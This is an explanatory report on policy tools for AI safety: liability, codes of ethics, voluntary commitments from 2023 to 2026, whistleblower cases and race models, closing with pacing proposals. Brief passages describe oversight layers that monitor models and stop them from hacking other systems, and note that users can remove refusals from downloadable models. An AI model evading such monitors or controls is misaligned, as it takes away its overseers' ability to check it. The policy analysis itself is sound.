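The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among students or professionals. In a situation resembling Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code were willing to write the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not see it.

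This finding has limits. Both groups heard that ethics mattered at the company, so the experiment measured only what a document adds to that message. The decisions were hypothetical, and a sample of this size could miss a small effect. Some earlier studies in other fields found that codes reduced unethical decisions, and others found no effect.

Real cases may be more persuasive than principles. McNamara and colleagues asked the students afterwards whether they had recognised any news stories, and 19 mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of the 19 would write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would. The researchers suggest that examples of what happened after similar decisions may influence developers more than a code of ethics. The scandal had by then cost Volkswagen about $30 billion and led to an estimated 59 early deaths in the United States. But the researchers did not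 choose who knew the story, and students who follow such news may already have been more scrupulous.

### Reaching the people who build AI

Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, divides ways of promoting beneficial AI into extrinsic measures, which constrain AI researchers or give them incentives regardless of what they want, and intrinsic measures, which encourage them to want beneficial AI. Baum points out that extrinsic measures also affect motives. Laws that require owners to clean up after their dogs mostly work with hardly any enforcement. By contrast, some people believe that a constitutional ban on burning the American flag would lead to more flag-burning, in protest.

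The dog law seems to contradict Arlen and Kornhauser's view that law needs enforcement, but neighbours can see whether dog owners comply. Hardly anyone outside an AI company can see whether it stopped testing a week early. To establish a norm, a testing law would need either much more inspection than a dog law or employees who notice violations and object.

Baum's intrinsic measures include building social norms among researchers, choosing messengers they respect, framing messages to make safe AI attractive and attaching stigma to AI that does not benefit society. Baum notes that there had been little research on promoting beneficial AI and borrows examples from fields such as environmental protection. The measures are best read as hypotheses, and the experiments above bear on some of them:

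- **Training.** Courses built around actual failures, including who suffered and what became of the engineers, look more promising than courses about principles.
- **Framing.** The French town explained its fine as protection for staff. A regulator could likewise present compulsory tests as a way to protect the public, and consult engineers on their design, instead of announcing a schedule of charges.
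- **Professional codes.** Reading a code may not change a decision, but an engineer who already has doubts can cite one as a reason to refuse.
- **Recruitment.** A company can raise its average w by hiring people who already care about safety, without changing anyone's mind.

Law can also change which preferences prevail in an industry. Arlen and Kornhauser describe a theory by Oren Bar-Gill and Chaim Fershtman in which rules that reward fair dealing let fair-minded traders prosper until they dominate the market. A licensing scheme that favoured careful developers might gradually select for careful founders, but regulators would have to tell careful companies from those that only look careful.

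### Whose preferences count inside a company?

The people who influence a company can have different values of w. Suppose the founders' w is 0.5, the investors' is 0 and the staff's is 1, and the company acts on an average weighted by influence. If the founders have 50% of the influence, the investors 40% and the staff 10%, the company's w is 0.35 and it tests for 2.1 weeks. If the founders then raise money and give 30 percentage points of their influence to the investors, the company's w falls to 0.2 and it stops testing, although nobody in it has changed their values.

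Real companies don't take averages, and a chief executive may simply decide. Still, the arithmetic suggests that teaching engineers to care will achieve little if they have no say. In this company, a training course that raised the staff's w from 0.5 to 1 would add only 0.05 to the total. Volkswagen's software engineers raised objections with their managers but not with the authorities, and the cars went on sale. AI staff can protest or resign, but a law that gave them a safe way to report concerns, or gave a safety officer the power to stop a release, would change who influences the decision without having to change anyone's values.

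Large companies also make it easy to avoid feeling responsible. Arlen and Kornhauser point out that people don't expect to feel guilty about harm they don't think they caused. McNamara and colleagues cite an earlier study of computer misuse at work, which found that codes of conduct had little effect and that employees' tendency to deny responsibility had a larger one. At an AI company, one person may shorten the test schedule, another approve the launch and a third publish the model, so that nobody feels they released something dangerous. If a rule required one named executive to sign the test results, that person would find it harder to avoid guilt, and the regulator would also know whom to penalise.

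### Should the state try?

It is not obvious that a government should make developers care more, even if it could. Gilbert and Hayashi (2021), in *Do Good Citizens Need Good Laws?*, analyse a driver who may injure a pedestrian and who comes to dislike causing harm. Their α, the weight the driver puts on that harm, corresponds to w. But guilt itself makes people worse off. Suppose a government raises a developer's w to 0.5. If it counts the developer's guilt as part of social cost, the best amount of testing rises from 7.2 weeks to 9.3. The extra two weeks cost about $21 million and prevent only about $18 million of actual harm, so they are worthwhile only because they reduce the developer's guilt.

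If the government ignores the guilt, the target stays at 7.2 weeks and the liability needed to reach it halves, from $1.8 billion to $900 million for an accident. This would help with developers that can't pay in full, but the government would have to instil guilt and then leave the pain it causes out of its calculation. Gilbert and Hayashi call this the virtue paradox. They find more promise in habits and moral commitments, which lead people to act as if they disliked causing harm. If a developer tests for seven weeks because it regards this as part of the job, the practice can work without guilt.

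Changing people's values also intrudes on their autonomy more than charging them does. Dau-Schmidt therefore reserves preference-shaping for conduct whose benefit to the offender society values little or not at all, such as theft. Releasing a useful AI model fits this category poorly, because customers gain from it and careful people can disagree about how much testing is enough. Hiding dangerous test results from a regulator is much closer to it. Criminal penalties and public condemnation suit hiding results better than they suit releasing a model two weeks too early.

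The autonomy objection is weaker for companies than for private citizens, because a company's choices about testing expose strangers to risk. A more practical worry is that officials may promote the wrong values. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over safeguards that the Pentagon wanted removed. A government with strong influence over what developers care about could make them less cautious.

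## Do voluntary commitments and professional norms hold when safety is costly?

A government can rarely change a developer's values quickly, but a developer can publicly promise to act as if it already cared about safety. Such a promise is a voluntary commitment if no law requires the developer to make or keep it. AI companies have made many of these commitments since 2023, and some have become expensive to keep.

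### How a promise can bind without a law

Suppose the developer in the running example promises to test every model for 7.2 weeks. Breaking the promise for one model saves it about $58 million. If outsiders find out with probability q, and the developer then loses R in business and goodwill, it keeps the promise only when q × R exceeds $58 million. The same calculation applies to a fine, but a voluntary promise has no official to set R or inspector to raise q.

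R, the value of the developer's reputation, depends on how long that reputation keeps earning money. Suppose a reputation for care earns the developer an extra $20 million a year, and it discounts future income at 10% a year. If the reputation lasts indefinitely, it is worth $200 million, and a 50% chance of discovery is enough to make the developer keep its promise, but a 25% chance is not. If the developer expects AI to change so fast that its reputation will be worthless after three years, the reputation is worth only about $50 million, and the developer breaks the promise even if discovery is certain.

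Customers can punish a developer by leaving, but they see the finished model rather than the tests, and they care most about harm to themselves. Staff know much more, and the leading companies compete for a small number of skilled researchers. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned, said publicly that safety had lost out to products, and joined Anthropic within weeks. Investors can push either way, depending on whether they worry more about a disaster or about a rival's launch. Governments can threaten to legislate if companies don't behave, but the threat works only if the companies believe it.

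### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. They promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company try to provoke dangerous behaviour from their models, to share information about risks, and to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

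*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

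| Indicator | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI's nature and limits | 0 |

Companies did best on promises that also helped sales, since every developer wants to advertise what its model can do. They did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper's main text also gives 22.9%, but with 11 zeros and no score above 66.7%, the average can't exceed 20.8%.) Companies scored 92% on labelling AI-generated pictures and sound, partly because those that make no such models received credit by default.

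These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well but has good reason not to describe how could score poorly. The scores also can't show what a company would have done without the promise. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74% and the other ten companies averaged 41%, but careful companies may have been more likely to join.

Wang and colleagues mainly blame the design of the commitments. The White House set up no way to monitor them, and much of the wording was too vague to test. The July version also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company behind the leaders had promised nothing about the models it sold.

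### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, setting its own limits on the risks it would tolerate. If a company couldn't keep a model's risks below those limits, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

Twelve companies published frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. But some signatories were late. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft in February 2025, missed its own May deadline for a final version, and published one in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before the model's safety report, and 60 British lawmakers later accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise, which Google denied.

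The Future of Life Institute grades companies on their safety practices, including those not covered by their commitments. In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, none of the eight companies received better than a C+. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, and the grades depend on its reviewers' judgement, so they are better for comparing companies than for deciding whether any of them is safe.

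### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both signed in 2023, were not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

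1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including measures to stop it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these.

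The accord is clearer than the 2023 commitments about who checks the promises, but it has no penalties. *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that it is not legally enforceable. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before.

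The signatories left open the possibility that the steps would become law, but the threat was weak because Trump promised the same day never to stifle the technology's growth. Voters were a more likely source of pressure. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Executives can try to make regulation less likely. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

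The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

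The promise to hire auditors is better than most of those from 2023 because outsiders can easily check whether a company has kept it. But Stan notes that it sets no deadline for finishing the audits or publishing the findings. If the companies also choose and pay their auditors, they will repeat the arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat.

A promise that the public can't read is weaker still, because outsiders can't hold the company to it. The voluntary federal reviews that Trump ordered in June 2026 have this problem. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups objected that the process was confidential and asked Trump to publish the framework behind it.

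### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first safety framework of the kind that the Seoul signatories later promised. If a model reached a stated level of ability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, the company would need stricter safeguards, and it implied that it would pause development and release until it had them. The policy led Anthropic to activate its third level of safeguards in May 2025, which includes filters that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, and the company has kept them since.

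On 24 February 2026 the company replaced the policy with a version that left out the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that the levels had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the tests could no longer show that the models were safe, but passing didn't prove they were dangerous. Longer laboratory studies also gave unclear results, and stronger models were available before the studies ended. Anthropic added that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to reach the next levels of security alone.

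Anthropic withdrew the promise mainly because of competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It had kept the promise while the burden was moderate, and withdrew it because it expected the burden to grow.

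Williams and Freund describe another flaw in the old policy. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a new level, because reaching one triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. If the developer in the running example had promised to test for 7.2 weeks whenever its own staff judged a model dangerous, a verdict of "not dangerous" would be worth $58 million to it. The measurement that triggers such a promise becomes less trustworthy as the promise becomes more expensive to keep.

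In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if it can do so at similar cost. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one goal, an automated way of finding weaknesses in its filters, almost three months early, though Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it was met.

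Critics dispute whether Anthropic broke its word. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it did. But a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund conclude that openly dropping a promise is better than keeping one the company wouldn't follow, though they accept that a pause would have been a far stronger warning to the world than a published report. They also point out that Anthropic never corrected people who thought the promise was unconditional. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the promise Anthropic signed in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks it can't control.

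On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, joined other critics in issuing *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Anthropic explained the February change in a long public post, so "quietly" is unfair, but the rest of the criticism doesn't depend on that word. More than 1,000 people signed, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The sale still raised over $81 billion, the most of any first share sale, and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. The price might have been higher without the controversy, but the loss of trust didn't deter investors much.

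On 30 November, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks to develop better protections against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay in January (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Johnson describes a delay in releasing the model, but ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a delay in training it. The difference matters because a company that postpones only the release can still use the model internally.

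No specific promise seems to have forced the delay, so Anthropic may have acted out of concern for safety or for its reputation. Its shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One day's share price is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't regard a six-week delay as a serious loss. At the running example's $10 million a week, the delay would cost $60 million, or 0.004% of Anthropic's value at its share sale. The real cost is surely higher, but a six-week delay is little evidence of how Anthropic would behave if safety required a year's delay.

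### Why did Moonshot make its model worse at hacking?

Moonshot, a Chinese developer that did not sign the Seoul commitments, also gave up some capability for safety. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. In November Moonshot published the model's weights for anyone to download.

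Law is the least likely explanation. China's main generative AI rules, in force since 2023, mostly concern the content that services show the public, and no known rule required this step. Officials may have applied informal pressure, but outsiders would probably not see it.

Reputation fits better, because many foreign businesses and governments distrust Chinese models and Moonshot publicised its precaution. Anyone can also download the model and test it, so someone would soon discover a false claim, and q in the earlier formula is close to 1.

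A professional norm could also have played a part. Users can remove the refusals from a downloadable model with a little extra training, and the developer can't withdraw the model once it is released. Removing dangerous material before release is one of the few precautions that still works afterwards, so an engineer who took misuse seriously would choose it. These explanations are compatible, and one decision isn't enough to tell them apart.

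The sacrifice was also small. The previous model scored 33% on the same test, so Moonshot could still sell a much more capable product. The evidence of a norm would be stronger if the company kept filtering its data after it began losing customers to a rival's unfiltered model.

### Protecting the people who object

Engineers are often the first to know when a company breaks a promise. Suppose 20 people would know if the developer in the running example skipped its tests, and each would have an independent 5% chance of telling someone outside. The chance that at least one would do so is 64%, and the developer keeps its promise if exposure would cost it more than about $90 million. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 1%, the chance of exposure falls to 18%, and exposure would have to cost more than about $317 million for the developer to keep its promise.

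Companies can create this fear through contracts. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it and had threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Sam Altman apologised, and the company released former staff from the agreements.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI says an investigation found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to the way he communicated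 with the outside evaluator METR, and that talking to METR was his job.

Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what the researchers shared. A company is entitled to protect secrets, and an employee could reveal far more than an evaluator needs. But whichever account is true, the dismissals can discourage other staff, because people who don't know what they may share will hold back even information they are allowed to share. In a joint letter, the three researchers said they feared that the company's messages about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

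Legal protection for such staff is patchy. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain safety staff who report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the authority to act, but not reports to a private evaluator such as METR. If Korbak's account is right, this protection would probably not have helped him. The European Union's general protections for whistleblowers have applied to breaches of its AI Act since August 2026, but a company can break a voluntary promise without breaching the Act. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect AI staff across the United States.

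Companies can protect whistleblowers themselves. Anthropic (2026) has published a policy that bars retaliation against staff who report breaches of its safety framework, and staff can use an anonymous channel to do so. These measures help with honest mistakes and careless managers, but they are less reassuring when the company's leaders decided to commit the breach, since they also control the channel.

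The White House Accord makes this problem more urgent, because outside auditors get much of their information from staff. Lawmakers could also protect staff who talk to auditors and evaluators, with limits on sharing model weights and other secrets that an audit doesn't require. Staff are harder to dismiss when they act together in large numbers, as more than 1,100 AI company employees did in a July 2026 letter about the pace of development.

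### Where norms succeed and where they fail

Professional norms have sometimes held even when they delayed research. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely held off until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety precautions in February 1975. In 1976 the American government turned these precautions into guidelines for the research it funded.

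That pause had advantages that a pause in AI would lack. It lasted only months, the field was small and relied mostly on public money, and few companies had anything to lose. A secret experiment was also of little use to a scientist who needed to publish it, whereas an AI developer can earn money from a secret method without publishing it.

Norms are also a good way to develop new practices. Within months of Anthropic's first safety framework, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later required them. No official in 2023 could have written a good rule about what a framework should contain, because hardly any existed to learn from.

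The chemical industry's experience is a warning against relying on voluntary commitments alone. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, American chemical companies set up a voluntary safety programme called Responsible Care. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than companies outside the programme. The programme had no explicit penalties at the time, so a company with a poor record could join to improve its reputation and change little.

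Competition makes promises more expensive to keep. If a rival's launch raised the cost of delay in the running example from $10 million a week to $30 million, skipping the tests would save about $200 million instead of $58 million. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to let it relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. If every company adopts such a clause, one company that releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards can free all the others to relax theirs.

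New owners may not feel bound by their predecessors' promises. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and the company left the European Union's voluntary code on disinformation in May 2023. Anthropic has a partial safeguard against this. When it decides to proceed partly because rivals pose similar risks, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, must approve the risk report.

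Promises are weakest when outsiders can't see whether the company keeps them. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that the research team never received close to that amount. Because OpenAI published no figures, the public learned this only after the team had broken up. Promising to publish the team's share of computing each quarter would have cost almost nothing, and outsiders could have noticed the shortfall within a few months.

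## Which instrument can slow a race between developers?

In a race, each developer gains by moving faster than its rivals, even if doing so makes its systems somewhat less safe. The earlier examples mostly treated a developer as if it had no rivals. When it has them, its best choice depends on what they do, and it may test less even if it has to pay for all the harm it causes.

### Two developers in one market

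Suppose two developers like the one in the running example are about to release similar models. Both face full liability, so an accident would cost either of them the whole $2 billion. Testing still costs each $10 million a week. A developer also loses $10 million of business to its rival for every week it releases after the other. The table shows each developer's expected cost in millions of dollars, counting business won or lost.

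| | B tests for 7.2 weeks | B tests for 3.2 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests for 7.2 weeks** | A: 129, B: 129 | A: 169, B: 107 |
| **A tests for 3.2 weeks** | A: 107, B: 169 | A: 147, B: 147 |

If B tests for 7.2 weeks, A is $22 million better off stopping after 3.2 weeks. It spends $40 million less on testing and wins $40 million of business from B, while its expected accident costs rise by about $58 million. A is also $22 million better off stopping after 3.2 weeks if B does. B faces the same choice, so both test for 3.2 weeks and neither wins any business. Each has expected costs $18 million higher than if both had tested for 7.2 weeks, and each model has a 5.8% chance of causing an accident instead of 2.9%.

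This is a collective action problem: everyone would gain if all held back, but each does better by not holding back. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, lists five conditions that help companies escape such a problem: trust, a large shared gain from cooperating, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain from exploiting others' caution, and a heavy shared loss if nobody cooperates. Trust alone would not help here, because A prefers to test less even when certain that B will test fully. The paper also considers why drug companies, which also profit from being early, don't lower their safety standards to compete. Its most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers together make carelessness too expensive.

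### How a race weakens each instrument

A week of testing now costs the developer $20 million, including lost business. It still costs society only $10 million, because the rival gains the business the developer loses. The best amount of testing is therefore still 7.2 weeks, but most instruments no longer achieve it.

| Instrument | Weeks of testing without a race | Weeks of testing in the race |
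|---|---|---|
| Full liability or a Pigouvian tax | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Leaders who give harm to others half the weight of their own losses (w = 0.5) | 3.7 | 0 |
| A subsidy of $9 million a week | 7.2 | 0 |
| A 7.2-week rule with an expected penalty of $100 million | 7.2 | 0 |
| A 7.2-week rule with an expected penalty of $130 million | 7.2 | 7.2 |

The developer with w at 0.5 gives up testing because the first week costs $20 million and prevents less than $18 million of the harm it cares about. The race also makes liability fail for more companies. Without a race, a developer with less than $577 million to lose does no testing, and in the race this cut-off doubles to about $1.15 billion.

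A government could strengthen each instrument. It could make an accident cost the developer $4 billion, twice the actual harm, or pay $19 million for each week of testing. But the right amount depends on how intense the race is, which changes whenever a rival catches up or falls behind. If the race ended and the developer still faced a $4 billion loss, it would test for 11.2 weeks.

A testing rule doesn't have this problem. The expected penalty has to exceed about $129 million instead of $58 million, but setting it higher than necessary does no harm, because the developer still tests for 7.2 weeks. The regulator needs to know how much testing is enough, but not how intense the race is. A rule that binds every rival is therefore the most suitable instrument for a race, provided the authorities can detect violations.

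Governments or companies could also make winning the race less valuable. The Windfall Clause would have AI companies promise in advance to share very large profits with society. If this halved the value of a week's lead to $5 million, developers under full liability would test for 4.8 weeks.

### When does speed hurt everyone?

The computer scientist The Anh Han and several co-authors have studied when a race needs regulating. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models two teams racing for a prize of 10,000 over about 100 rounds. In each round, a team can take precautions, which costs a little and keeps its speed at 1, or skip them and move at a higher speed, s. Teams that finish together share the prize. If a team that skipped precautions wins or ties, it loses everything with probability p, the chance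 of a disaster. The model has a population of 100 teams, which tend to copy those that do better.

Suppose s is 1.5. Two careful teams finish in 100 rounds and earn 50 each per round. Two careless teams finish in about 67 rounds and earn 75 × (1 − p) each per round. A careless team that races a careful one wins the whole prize, so it earns 150 × (1 − p) per round, while the careful team gets almost nothing. These figures leave out the small sums that teams earn and spend along the way.

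| Chance of disaster | Each of two careful teams | Each of two careless teams | A careless team facing a careful one | What most teams end up doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 60 | 120 | Skipping precautions |
| 0.5 | 50 | 37.5 | 75 | Skipping precautions |
| 0.7 | 50 | 22.5 | 45 | Skipping precautions |
| 0.9 | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | Taking precautions |

Two careful teams do better than two careless ones when p is above 1 − 1/s, or 0.33 in this case. But care spreads through the population only if a careful team does better than a careless one when half the other teams are careless, which requires p to be above 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78. Between 0.33 and 0.78, the teams race even though all would be better off taking care. Han and colleagues conclude that only this range needs regulation.

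The table also shows that races within this range can have different causes. At a risk of 0.5, a team gains by racing even if it knows its rival will be careful. At 0.7, it would earn 45 by racing a careful rival and 50 by being careful too, so it races only because it fears that its rival will. Inspections that showed each team what the other was doing could prevent the race at 0.7 but not at 0.5.

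A team that starts out careful and then copies its rival's last move doesn't fare better, although this strategy sustains cooperation in many repeated games. Catching careless teams some of the time and taking away their earnings for that round doesn't help either, because those earnings are tiny compared with the prize. For the same reason, a fine based on a developer's current turnover, like the European Union's, may be too small if the developer expects winning to be worth many times that turnover.

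### Penalties, rewards and promises

Han and colleagues then let careful teams punish careless ones by slowing them down, which also slows the punishers. In practice, a company might report a rival's misconduct or refuse to work with it. Punishment helps even when it slows both teams equally. If each punishment slows both teams by 1.125, three quarters of a careless team's speed, punishers do better than careless teams when the risk is above about 0.56, compared with 0.78 without punishment. If it stops both teams completely, punishers do better wherever racing hurts everyone.

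But penalties can also make teams too careful. If punishing sets the punisher back only a little and slows the target a lot, careful teams take over even when the risk is below 0.33 and all the teams would earn more by going fast. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

Rewards avoid this problem. In the model, a team can slow itself down to speed up a careful rival, for instance by sharing staff or knowledge. If this slows the giver by 1.5 and speeds up the receiver by 3, teams that give rewards do better than careless ones when the risk is above about 0.44. Rewards are usually less effective than penalties at stopping a harmful race, except when they slow the giver a lot and speed up the receiver by much more. But they don't discourage speed when the risk is low, because careful teams that accept rewards but give none always do better than those that give them. Han and colleagues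 therefore recommend rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and penalties when the risk is clearly high.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which two teams can agree beforehand to take precautions. The agreement holds only if both accept it. If a team accepts and then cheats, its rival or an outside institution such as the European Union can punish it. A team that refuses can skip precautions without punishment, but its rival will then skip them too.

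No team can profit from a rival's caution by refusing an agreement to be careful. At a risk of 0.5, a pair that has agreed earns 50 each and a pair that hasn't earns 37.5 each, so agreements spread. At 0.2, a pair without an agreement earns 60 each, so teams refuse, which is also the better outcome for them. The regulator doesn't need to know the risk, because the teams' choices reflect it. If the punishment for breaking an agreement is weak, however, some teams promise to be careful and then cheat. The White House Accord of 2026 has this weakness because it has no penalties.

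These results depend on several assumptions:

- A disaster wipes out the careless team's own winnings and harms nobody else. In the running example, outsiders bear nine tenths of the harm. At a risk of 0.2, the extra speed is no longer worthwhile for society if a disaster costs outsiders more than about two thirds of the prize.
- The prize is far larger than anything the teams earn along the way.
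- Each race has two teams with fixed speeds, and the population contains many other teams to copy. Only a handful of companies build frontier models. Han and colleagues say that races with more participants give the same qualitative results.
- Teams can see whether their rivals took precautions.

The assumption that a race does not harm outsiders matters most for voluntary agreements. Letting two companies race because neither would sign an agreement is acceptable only if they alone are harmed when something goes wrong. Penalizing companies that stay out would remove their freedom to refuse, but the regulator would then have to judge the risk itself.

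### The 2026 proposals

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They write that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that companies and countries face a collective action problem because each is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they don't choose an instrument. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that the signatories worked at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The letter later had 1,171 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic.

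Later proposals do. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warning that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed in November with five principles for a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, gives the details:

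1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed third parties would test models and could block both their release and internal training.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors do.
4. Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
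5. Companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had kept up.

All of these are command-and-control rules. The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with ever less human involvement. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, during which it won't use a new frontier model for research meant to make future models more capable, though it can still use the model for safety and security work.

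A wait of 60 days is longer than the 7.2 weeks (about 50 days) of testing in the running example, so a developer could finish its tests without delaying its research any further. But the wait applies only to using a model to build the next one. A developer could still sell the model early, so the rule would slow a race in research more than a race for customers.

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would agree on these limits and would need new safeguards before each increase. Altman expects the limits to rise as human abilities and confidence in safety measures grow, according to a statement quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. The commitment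 is voluntary and would rest partly on pretraining loss or perplexity, the disputed measure of how well a model predicts text.

According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act draft would instead let government officials require limits on how fast capabilities grow. If a limit worked, a developer that reached it early would have to wait while its rivals caught up, so it would gain less by rushing. This would also partly restore the effect of liability. But officials would first need a measure of capability that companies couldn't easily manipulate.

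| Proposal | Instrument | What it would slow |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | None chosen | Automated AI research |
| Amodei's proposed law | Command-and-control rules | The use of new models to build the next, and training or release when safety lags behind |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Voluntary commitment | Anthropic's own research |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Voluntary commitment | How far AI exceeds human ability |
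| SAFE AI draft | Command-and-control rule | Growth in capabilities |

None of these proposals relies on a tax or subsidy. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants to keep existing liability law but thinks it is not enough alone. Mowshowitz agrees, because the incentives that liability creates don't match what safety requires. In the race table, even developers that pay for all the harm test for less than half the ideal time, which supports this view.

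### Would a slowdown help China?

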